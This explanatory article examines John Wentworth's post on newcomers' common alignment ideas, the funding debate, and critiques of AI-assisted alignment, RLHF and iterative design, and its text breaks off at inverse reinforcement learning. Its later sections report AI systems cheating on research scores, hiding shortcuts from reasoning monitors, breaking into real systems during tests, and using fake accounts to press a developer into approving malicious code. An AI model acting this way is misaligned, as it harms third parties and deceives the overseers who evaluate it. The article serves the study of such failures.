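# John Wentworth's "Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas": its argument about newcomers to AI alignment, and the replies

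## What the post claims, and the funding question behind it

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, especially ones more capable than people, pursue what their makers or users intend. The field is preparadigmatic, meaning that its researchers have no agreed framework for stating its problems or judging proposed solutions. Much of their discussion takes place on LessWrong, a web forum where people post and debate unfinished research. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, published *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* there on 9 September 2022. The short post is about newcomers to the field. Wentworth thinks that most of them start with one of a handful of proposals that will not solve the problem, which he calls "Bad Ideas". He thinks they take about five years to move past it, and that training can shorten that time. He warns at the top that the post contains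 "lots of highly subjective and tentative personal impressions", and every figure in it is his own estimate.

Wentworth himself came to alignment from outside the field. He left a data science job in late 2018 and won his first research grant about a year later, as he recounted in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). In the summer of 2022 he trained about a dozen people in MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, and the post draws heavily on that experience.

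Money was easy to come by at the time. In the 2021 essay, Wentworth told technically trained readers that "nowadays, we have money" and that the field's main grantmaker complained of having too few good projects to fund. Holden Karnofsky likewise wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) that a lot of funding and talent was "looking for a way to help". A commenter on a later Wentworth post, *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), put 2022 AI safety spending at over $70 million in 53 grants for Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, and about $5 million in 135 grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, which often pays individuals. With so much money available, some people asked, in Wentworth's paraphrase, "why not fund basically everyone who wants to try it?"

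### The argument, premise by premise

The people who asked this had an argument, modelled on venture capital. With Wentworth's answer attached, it runs as follows:

1. The best few researchers produce more than everyone else combined.
2. Funders are not good at telling in advance who those few will be.
3. Funders should therefore place many uncorrelated bets, that is, back many projects whose chances do not depend on one another.
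4. Most newcomers to alignment start with the same few ideas.
5. Paying every newcomer therefore buys correlated bets, projects that tend to succeed or fail together because they rest on the same idea.

Wentworth does not dispute that rare successes are a reason to make many bets, but he objects that funding everyone does not produce the right kind of bets.

Philanthropists know the first half of the argument as hits-based giving. Open Philanthropy said it was open to funding work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. The organisation is now called Coefficient Giving, and its *Hits-Based Giving* keeps the comparison with venture capital but qualifies the second premise. It describes hits as "rare and hard to predict", but also reports, as one of the funder's most consistent findings, that past performance predicts future results. That finding is little help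 with newcomers, who by definition have no record in alignment, so the premise that hits are hard to predict is most plausible for them.

Kat Woods and Amber Dawn Ace wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that one of the new researchers might be just a year away from the crucial insight. A commenter there doubted that the number of people in a field tracks its progress. In the comments on the LessWrong post *How to turn money into AI safety*, readers argued over whether easy grants attract frauds and whether a pay cut would filter for idealism. Wentworth's objection differs from these because it would hold even if every applicant were sincere and able.

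### The ideas on the list

Wentworth sorts the common first proposals by the background of the person who makes them.

Wentworth guesses that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some variant of training an AI to help align AI. The helper might interpret another AI's internals, point out problems in another AI's plan, or help people design an aligned system. Wentworth gives no percentage for any other group.

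People who know fewer of the standard alignment arguments start with "iterate until the problems go away" or with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly.

People inclined toward theory, or with a background in older AI research, reinvent inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers what an agent wants from how it behaves, or its cooperative form (CIRL), a game in which a machine serves a human's goal, which only the human knows. Wentworth's first Bad Idea was a variant of CIRL. He described it in notes from about 2016 and 2017, which he turned into a post in 2020.

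The post doesn't explain why these ideas fail. When a reader, Chris Leong, asked for the reasons, another user pointed to *Why Not Just...*, a separate series in which Wentworth criticizes a few of the proposals. The omission matters to the funding argument because a funder would welcome many people working on the same idea if it were likely to work.

### What correlation costs

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a funder pays for 100 projects, each with a 2% chance of solving a given problem. If the projects are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Now suppose the projects are instead twenty copies each of five independent ideas, and each idea works for all twenty copies or for none. The chance that at least one project succeeds falls to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. The expected number of successes is two in both cases, but the copies succeed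 twenty at a time, when one solution would be enough.

People working on the same idea may not all fail together. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who comments as evhub, replied to Wentworth that the proposals for AI helpers are less ideas for solving alignment than "entire research topics unto themselves". Twenty people working on one research topic can do twenty different things. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the five ideas has a 20% chance of being sound, and each project on a sound idea has a 10% chance of succeeding. Each project still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds is now about 62%, which removes most of the loss from working on the same few ideas.

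The difference affects how many people should work on an unpromising idea. Wentworth, answering another commenter, allowed that "maybe one or two people" might work on something unlikely in order to decorrelate their bets, but thought that most should ignore it. If all projects on an idea succeed or fail together, one or two people are enough. Under the looser assumptions, two projects have a 3.8% chance of producing at least one success and twenty have nearly 18%, so stopping at two would lose most of the value.

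Ideas that look different can also be correlated. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, checked seven alignment techniques against seven ways they can fail, to see whether several safeguards on the same AI system would fail at once. The funder's question is slightly different, but the arithmetic is similar. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in ten billion if they are independent, and one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes, though with notable variation. One possible shared failure mode is a high "safety tax", a cost in performance or money that gives developers a reason to skip the technique. The seven techniques include human feedback and debate between AIs, both closely related to proposals on Wentworth's list. If all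 five ideas in the invented example depended on one doubtful assumption and failed with it, the funder would have the same 2% chance of success as with a single idea.

### Do first ideas really cluster?

The best available test comes from a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which ended about seven months before the post. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), then a two-person organisation, ran it. In ARC's set-up, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a robber, or the AI itself, may tamper with the cameras. The task is to find a training method that makes the AI report what happened to the diamond, even though it is easier for the AI to learn to report what a person watching the cameras would believe. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* explained that for every training strategy its researchers had thought of, they could describe a case in which the trained model would answer badly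 even though it had the knowledge to answer well. Entrants had to propose a strategy that worked in the known cases.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. A modest number of families of proposals covered about 90% of the submissions. Most explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and its researchers admitted that they "underestimated how much convergence there would be". The results list 29 winning entries under six strategies, with 16 under a single strategy.

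ARC grouped proposals by the counterexample that defeats them. Those in the largest family all train a second AI on some task and reward the first for giving answers that help the second. The first AI can then hide information for the second in its choice of words. Entrants fixed this in various ways, for instance by stripping down the wording or requiring answers to be consistent with one another. ARC then described a second counterexample that still defeats the whole group, in which the AI hides its message in answers that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. But ARC's standard was harsh. It counted a proposal as broken if anyone could describe a possible world in which it failed, and it conceded that this last counterexample needed a further pessimistic assumption. Projects that share a worst case may still perform differently in practice.

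The contest is good evidence for Wentworth's claim that ideas cluster, but weaker evidence for his claim about newcomers. Karnofsky had urged people without much background to enter, and ARC feared that able people were ruling themselves out. But the winners also included Karnofsky himself, under two different strategies, and established researchers such as Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind and Abram Demski, so experienced people converged too. Everyone was also answering the same narrow question after reading the same worked examples, which makes answers more alike than an open invitation to "solve alignment" would. Many proposals used AI assistants to help the human judge, which Wentworth says is the most common first idea, but ARC gave no count to compare with his 75%.

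The remaining tenth, about twenty proposals, fell outside the main families, and ARC said that several submissions contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples new to it. Proposals outside the main families may matter most to a funder who relies on rare successes. If 75 of the 100 hypothetical projects are copies of one idea, in line with Wentworth's guess, and the other 25 are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 41%. The funder has paid for 100 projects and got 26 distinct ideas, which is expensive but far from worthless. A funder who can recognise the common idea in an application could also decline most of the copies and keep the rest.

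How much newcomers' ideas cluster may depend on whom the field recruits. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller suggested that established academics might bring bad ideas particular to their disciplines, so that a psychology professor would make different mistakes from an economist or a moral philosopher. He gave no examples, but the suggestion fits Wentworth's list, where the first idea already varies with background. If Miller is right, funders could diversify cheaply by backing people from different disciplines. Wentworth's 2021 essay had advised newcomers to use knowledge that others in the field lack, and quoted the researcher Adam Shimi's observation that people who seek an untried direction mostly pick the most obvious one. A recent commenter on the 2022 post, foodforthought, who describes themselves as a senior member of another discipline, argued instead that in a young field the insiders'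 ideas are too alike.

Wentworth's report deserves some weight because a mentor is well placed to notice when the same proposal keeps coming up. But his impression cannot yield a reliable percentage. The people he met had sought out alignment, and those he met in MATS had applied to one selective programme. He also decided for himself what counted as a "variant" of an idea, and a broad enough definition could cover almost any proposal. Finally, a funder cannot tell from a person's first idea what they will be working on by the time the grant arrives.

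### Who should get the money?

A commenter called Yitz pointed out that the post opens with a question about funding and never quite answers it. Yitz argued that flawed first ideas are no reason to refuse people money, since someone who can do research full time will probably mature faster than someone who also has to earn a living, and added that Wentworth himself had grown while on a grant. Wentworth replied that he thought he had done most of his maturing before his first grant, but he accepted much of the rest. He wanted "a whole different model", in which funders pay newcomers to go through the process of maturing, probably with resources built for the purpose, instead of relying on research to mature them as a side effect. He thus objects to paying people to carry out their first idea.

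David Manheim replied that this was roughly how things already worked. He said basically anyone "at all promising" who wanted to work on alignment full time and was willing to learn could get money for at least a few months of study. The open question, he said, was whether to fund someone for a particular project, and an applicant whose project was on Wentworth's list would need a really great argument for it. Most had no such argument, and then found another idea, went off to learn more, or left. Another commenter, ChristianKl, asked how Manheim defined "at all promising", but the thread contains no answer. Without a definition, the claim is hard to test, because any rejected applicant can be called unpromising after the fact. Readers were also sceptical, giving the comment a score of minus 16 in LessWrong's separate vote for agreement.

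Wentworth later gave a stronger reason for caution than wasted grants. In the comments on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, where someone had imagined $100 billion a year for alignment, he argued that a field's median researchers, not its best, decide which work succeeds. That much money would attract people with useless projects, who would soon make up over 90% of the field, set its standards and award its grants. He argued that cancer research survives such pressures because clinical trials show what works, and that alignment has no equivalent. The commenter had already argued the opposite, that even a horribly inefficient system produces more than a few hundred well-coordinated people. Another reply pointed out that alignment had fewer researchers than linguistics, so it was hardly near the point where more money stops helping.

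The funding surplus behind the original question did not last. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been giving freely to the field, collapsed two months after the post, and by July 2023 Wentworth was hearing from grantmakers that they had more good applicants than money. Grants for training junior people, which he had recommended to Yitz, now made "a lot less sense" for funders. Funding has since grown again, at least at the largest funder. According to BusinessDay's *The money is changing. Africa's institutions should be ready for it*, Coefficient Giving has passed a billion dollars a year across all its causes and expects to grow by half in each of the next two years.

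## Training an AI to help align AI

Training an AI to help align AI is the most common first idea on Wentworth's list, and he names three versions of it. An AI could interpret another AI's internals, for example by scanning a neural network for any part that works out how to find software security holes when nobody has asked for that. An AI could point out problems in another AI's plan. If one model proposed a method for training its successor, another might warn that the method would reward the successor for hiding its mistakes, and a person would then decide which model was right. Or an AI could help people design an aligned system by inventing training methods and testing them on small models.

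Wentworth explained in other posts why he doubted these proposals. In one, he argued against relying on one powerful AI to keep another in check. In another, he argued that people who do not understand alignment cannot successfully hand the research to an AI.

### Godzilla against Mega-Godzilla

In 2022 Wentworth compared such plans to asking Godzilla to stop Mega-Godzilla from terrorizing Japan, and called them "Godzilla strategies". He imagines a mayor of Tokyo whose researchers have an answer to every problem the mayor can think of. Wentworth says the mayor should still refuse, for these reasons:

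1. Something unforeseen will go wrong, as it always does when people try something new and complicated.
2. Nobody will be able to recover, because people were relying on the helper AI to notice the problems that they could not notice themselves.
3. Fixing the failures that researchers already know about leaves the unforeseen ones in place.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody could recover from the AI's mistakes. If an overseer AI misses something, no human can catch it. If two AIs debate a plan and neither mentions a flaw, the human judge has no other source of warnings. And if one AI designs another badly, people probably won't have a test that reveals the fault, since they would already have used such a test on the designer.

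A reader worried that researchers reject ideas merely because they are not guaranteed to work. Wentworth replied that he wants something weaker than a guarantee, a robust plan that still works when something unforeseen goes wrong. He treats each known failure as an example of a broader class. He thinks newcomers often miss this when they reply that a particular failure is unlikely, because the same weakness may cause many others that nobody has described.

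Engineers in the comments on the Godzilla post objected that they build reliable systems out of unreliable parts all the time. One worked for a company that had sold billions of dollars' worth of products whose software detects and repairs hardware errors. The same commenter added that server memory can commonly correct one wrong bit and detect two. Wentworth answered that error-correcting codes rest on information theory, which engineers can use to work out exactly which errors a code will catch and how much overhead it adds. He said he would be far more optimistic about having one AI oversee another if alignment had a theory that solid.

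Another commenter pointed out that safety engineering usually assumes that failures are random and mostly independent. A misaligned AI, unlike a faulty memory chip, might search for errors that the checks on it will miss. Dung and Mai conclude that alignment techniques share many failure modes, which is another reason not to expect independent failures. Still, the lack of a theory is a reason to distrust a scheme but does not prove that it will fail.

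Wentworth's analogy also assumes that the helper is already a monster. One commenter proposed starting instead with a Tokyo policeman, meaning an AI of roughly human ability that people can understand. The policeman helps create a slightly more powerful policeman, and so on up the chain, until one reports that the next step would be a Godzilla and that it does not know how to avoid this. Wentworth thought a chain of a hundred links would only guarantee that something went wrong. The commenter replied that many interlinked chains would survive a single broken link. That is true if the chains break in different places, but chains of AIs trained by the same method could share its faults.

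Wentworth conceded that, with sufficiently good interpretability tools, a plan that used one AI against another might have a decent chance of working. But he thought the tools would be providing nearly all the safety, and that the extra AI might do harm by making the system more complex and brittle. He therefore objects to plans whose safety depends on an AI reading a network's internals, but not to the goal of reading them.

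### The client who cannot judge the work

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) begins with a comic video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven perpendicular red lines, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client takes the explanation as a yes. Wentworth thinks that people who hand alignment research to an AI would be in the client's position, even if the AI were not hostile.

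The video includes a competent expert, but Wentworth says a real client might easily hire a fool or a charlatan, because it takes some expertise to recognise an expert. Prompting or training an AI to behave like an expert is the equivalent of hiring one. People who cannot tell good alignment research from bad will not know which behaviour to reward.

The client may also misread the answer. In Wentworth's example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. The model writes whatever text would usually follow such a question on the internet. A colleague inspects the model with interpretability tools and correctly reports that it is only predicting text. The colleague's boss is relieved that the model is not trying to deceive anyone and decides to trust the answer, even though the report doesn't show whether the action is a good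 one.

Wentworth had in mind GPT-3, an early model that mostly continued whatever text it was given. Developers have since trained models to answer questions, so the example is dated, but people could still make the boss's mistake because a model can be wrong even when it is trying to answer. Wentworth expected at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment to spot this error, and said that real errors would be subtler.

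He worries most about the client not noticing the failure, because people cannot fix a problem by trying again if they do not know it exists.

Wentworth considers two remedies, the first of which is a better interface. He recounts that pilots of a certain aircraft kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land because its lever was identical to the one for the flaps. Putting a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever solved the problem. But whoever designs an interface for alignment research must already know which mistakes to prevent, so Wentworth prefers the second remedy, which is for the client to learn more about alignment. He expects even incomplete knowledge to help, and he advises anyone who hopes to outsource alignment research to study alignment first.

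A commenter objected that the argument applies equally to human researchers. If people cannot recognise a good solution, humans will not solve alignment either, so the argument gives no reason to prefer them to machines. Someone replied that people who want to outsource alignment are usually trying to avoid its hard problems. Another commenter disagreed, saying that people should do alignment research now, partly so that they can automate it later. This commenter argued that if today's researchers could succeed given a lot more time, they would have a reasonable chance with the help of many AIs of roughly human ability. On that view, experts should do the outsourcing, which is close to Wentworth's own advice.

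### When is checking easier than producing?

People who hope to outsource alignment to AI mostly rely on the principle that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it. In a review below Wentworth's essay, a reader complained that Wentworth had not properly engaged with this principle. The reviewer argued that if it were mostly false, even someone who fully solved alignment would be unable to convince most of the people who mattered, and the reviewer did not think the world was like that. But the reviewer defended outsourcing only for cautious developers who move one step at a time, think for a long time about each proposal, and have strong protection against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build. A reckless company might ask its AI for advice and receive a reckless plan.

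The principle is weakest when someone has optimised the work to impress the checker. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier proposal for automating the research, argued that selecting for strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also selects for strategies that fool the reviewer. Checking is also hard when experts disagree, and an AI's reports on such questions might leave people as unsure as the experts' arguments do. *Training AI to do alignment research*, a 2025 post that goes on to dispute this worry, gives the example of people's confusion in 2021 about whether Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, both prominent alignment researchers, was right about how fast AI would take off. Most readers were still unsure after hearing their arguments.

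*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A task is crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. It is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, since anyone can say whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Deciding what an experiment on a small, harmless model implies about a much more capable one may be such a task.

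The Alignment Research Center's contest on eliciting latent knowledge suggests that an AI critic is easier to check when it finds a fault than when it finds nothing. The center could reject whole families of proposals by describing one case in which they failed. People could check such a counterexample from an AI fairly easily, but if the AI reported that it had looked for counterexamples and found none, they would have to judge how good the search was.

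### Hubinger's disagreement

Evan Hubinger, who had described the proposals for AI helpers as whole research topics, also told Wentworth that he did not think they were "crazy or bad ideas at all". He agreed that nobody knew how to make any of them work, but he considered all of them reasonable directions for someone who wanted to work on their open problems. He offered to argue for them.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a solution. Wentworth asks whether a proposal would align a powerful AI if people relied on it, while Hubinger asks whether it is a good subject to work on. Both could be right about a newcomer who suggests training an AI to interpret another AI, since the subject may deserve years of study even though the newcomer has not yet said how to solve anything. Another commenter, Nicholas Kross, had come to see their own proposals, in Hubinger's terms, as topics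 rather than ideas, and had put them aside to study the key problems in more depth, as Wentworth would have advised.

Some disagreement about the ideas themselves remains. Wentworth thinks an AI helper adds little to a plan and may make it worse, so he would expect research on AI helpers to yield little unless it produced something else of value, such as better interpretability tools. Hubinger has kept working in this area. He now leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the selected work on his profile includes a July 2025 post on building and evaluating AI agents that audit other models for alignment. He also gave feedback on the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, whose view of the risks is much closer to Wentworth's.

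### What AI researchers have done so far

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. In a talk on automating alignment, he said he was most optimistic about work that people can test through experiments, formal methods or both. He hopes that automating this work first will help people automate what he calls conceptual alignment research. In Wentworth's terms, the client would start by buying only work it can check, then use that work to become a better client. Most of the evidence so far concerns the work that is easier to check.

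AI companies use AI in their research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how coding agents are speeding up its own work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). These figures are about AI research in general and do not measure whether people could recognise a flawed alignment proposal. A company would adopt agents that saved time whether or not they could help with alignment. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI published an earlier account of this speed-up in September 2026, as its chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

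Two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme measured alignment work directly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a weak model trains a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the gap between the two models that the training closes. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right, the strong model could get at most 80%, and training brings it to 75%, the score is 15/20, or 0.75. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

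The best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks but only 0.47 on coding. When the researchers tried it on one of Anthropic's own models at production scale, it made no statistically significant difference. Some of the agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. They could detect both the cheating and the disappointing result at scale because the problem had an objective score, but they said most alignment problems are harder to score. They also suggested that the bottleneck in alignment research might move from producing ideas to evaluating them, and Wentworth would probably agree.

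The other study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), gave Claude agents the more practical job of finding training methods that reduce ten known faults, including deception, flattery and leaks of private information. For each fault, the agents tried to improve a model on three to five benchmarks at once. The score was a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. The best methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

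On all seven faults for which human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison was biased towards the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Anthropic also reported a test that closely resembled the third proposal on Wentworth's list, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours looking for ways to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

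This is real alignment work, but the researchers set it up to avoid the client problem. Chen and colleagues explain that they use benchmarks to test whether a fix works, so that nobody has to rely on fallible human judgement. Someone still had to know which faults to look for and how to measure them, which is the expertise Wentworth says a client needs. The paper version of the study has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

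The check for cheating is more like the situation Wentworth described. Anthropic used Opus 4.8 to read about 1,600 transcripts of the research agents, which also ran on Opus 4.8, and it found attempts to cheat in 39. That count doesn't show how many attempts it missed. Anthropic was "cautiously optimistic" that it had caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warned that this might not be true of future models.

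The agents also tended to start with the same few ideas, as Wentworth complains that newcomers do. In the April experiment, agents without separate starting points quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. In the August study, 98% of the methods proposed against flattery used the same published technique. The clustering seems to have done little harm in that study, since Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the range of ideas the agents explored and their success. With a reliable score, researchers can keep refining a common idea and see whether it is getting better.

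Without such a score, similar errors are harder to detect. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that produces ten papers, each giving evidence that the next AI is not scheming (covertly pursuing its own goal). Suppose, with invented numbers, that people start out thinking there is a 50% chance of scheming, and that each paper doubles the odds against it. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which leaves the chance at 33%. The overall conclusion could be badly wrong even if every paper is sound on its own terms. This can happen without sabotage, and the researchers think the danger is greater with AI authors, because their shared training makes their errors more alike and their mistakes may not resemble the human ones that reviewers know how to spot.

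They call for research rather than for giving up on automation. They want to know whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to the others, and how to help people judge difficult work, for example through debate between AIs. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, tested debate on problems in code, logic and mathematics, with a weaker AI as the judge. Debate produced better results than consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single AI, but only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. If the same is true of people, AI critics would be most useful to a client who already understands a good deal about alignment, and might do little for the one in Wentworth's video.

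## Human feedback, iteration and learning values from behaviour

The other proposals on Wentworth's list don't use an AI helper, but they still rely on human judgement, so the client who cannot judge the work is a problem for them too. Wentworth objects most strongly to training on ratings, because he thinks it makes a system's remaining faults harder to see.

### Rewarding what looks good

RLHF has three steps:

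1. People see two of a model's answers to the same request and pick the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. A lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.
3. Developers train the original model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

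The later steps don't correct mistakes that raters make consistently. If raters prefer confident answers, the reward model learns to score those answers higher, and the trained model gives more confident answers whether or not they are more accurate.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth compares RLHF to a software executive paying developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers will fix some bugs, but it is often easier to stop the software reporting an error than to remove its cause, so customers still experience failures that the dashboard no longer shows. RLHF similarly favours mistakes that raters overlook over those they notice, without anyone having to plan it. Wentworth points out that this happens even with weak models.

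Suppose a model makes 100 kinds of mistake and raters notice 70 of them. Training removes 50 of the 70 and turns the other 20 into mistakes that raters miss. The model has improved, since it now makes 50 kinds of mistake instead of 100. But raters miss all 50, up from 30 before training.

Wentworth called RLHF "uniquely terrible" because it was the only alignment scheme he knew of that made problems less visible. That seems too strong, since any training against a visible sign of trouble can have the same effect. He makes this wider point himself when he says that a company might well see some problems in advance and train until it no longer notices them. Much also depends on how training generalises. The story of the executive does not rule out that a model trained to avoid the mistakes people catch might become more careful in general and make fewer hidden mistakes too.

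### When trial and error works

Most engineers "iterate until the problems go away" by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong, changing it and trying again. Wentworth accepts this method where it works, but it depends on people being able to notice failures and survive them. It could fail for AI if capabilities jump so suddenly that the first powerful system has to be right first time, if a system behaves well in tests in order to deceive the testers, or if the testers never think of the right question. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a language model for a cheap fusion generator to power a house. The generator works, and the plans spread before anyone asks whether the design can easily become a bomb, which tests of its power output would not show.

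Some faults take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and only a large test lasting decades would have revealed the harm. Some goals are also hard to measure. In an example Wentworth borrows from Paul Christiano, trial and error can teach a machine to persuade Bob to vote for Alice more easily than it can teach the machine to help Bob work out whether he should. This is because a machine that persuaded Bob would also get him to report that he had thought it through.

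One objection is that organisations hide problems from themselves all the time, yet humanity has survived. Wentworth answers that humanity was hard to wipe out with twentieth-century capabilities. His argument therefore allows plenty of iteration on weak systems, and applies fully only to systems whose mistakes could be fatal.

He also concludes from it that researchers should concentrate on the cases where iteration fails, because if iteration can solve alignment, people will probably survive anyway. That follows only if developers would iterate well without help. A company in a hurry might skip the tests, and a researcher who made its failures easier to see could then help fix a situation that was solvable but going wrong. Researchers can also make a problem easier to work on by trial and error. The Alignment Research Center did this in its contest, where people could test a proposal against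 a distant danger by writing a counterexample.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher and novelist, defended iteration in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He imagines an AI of roughly human ability, working as a large team of copies, that mostly accepts correction and shutdown because its training rewarded this. A very cautious group reads its reasoning, probes its internals and sets traps for it. Harms sorts Wentworth's dangers into three groups and guesses the chance that each causes disaster: 25% for a sudden jump in ability, 50% for deception and hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about what to aim at. If the dangers are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. It could be as high as 30% if they overlap, since a group careful enough to avoid one would tend to avoid the others.

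Harms and Wentworth agree that the plan would probably fail, but disagree about whether anyone can know in advance that it will. The difference between an 11% chance of success and no chance is large for a funder who relies on rare successes.

### What training has done to recent models

Google accidentally ran something close to the executive's bonus scheme. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly, also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

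Google's full safety report, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned in the model's reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. The penalty may not explain the overall rise, since a model can discover more shortcuts as training goes on. It probably does explain why more shortcuts went unmentioned, because mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process.

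This was a small run and not part of any production model, but it is good evidence that penalising a visible sign of a fault can remove the sign faster than the fault. It also shows iteration working. Google discovered the effect by comparing the models' reasoning with traces of shortcuts in their solutions, and it cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Developers who keep one source of evidence out of training can still check the others against it. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that further training can make an agent better at evading an imperfect monitor, which would make such checks harder.

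Failures can also stay hidden because nobody looks in the right place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns tests in which Claude models broke into real systems after a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August it found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Although the fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months, Anthropic could still notify the people affected and widen its search. The same delay would be much worse with a system that could do lasting damage in a day.

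In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment in its models is very unlikely to have escaped its notice, partly because of its experience with earlier models. The limitations listed in the report include two of Wentworth's reasons for expecting iteration to fail: capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

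METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. If they are right, today's failures are survivable because the models are still too weak to do worse, and that protection will disappear as the models improve.

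Some evidence points the other way. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Iteration also succeeded in the experiments where Claude agents reduced known faults by trying training methods and keeping what scored well. Training for reward does not always produce a model that seeks reward. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, and OpenAI devised a test of whether a model acts to satisfy its grader or some other authority, such as users or the law. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the shift towards the grader.

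However, better behaviour can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the reason. The lower count of bad actions doesn't settle the question, because training may have improved the models or the models may have detected that they were in a test.

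### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain a given behaviour, without using ratings. A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a value. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with that rule and finds behaviour that earns a lot of reward.

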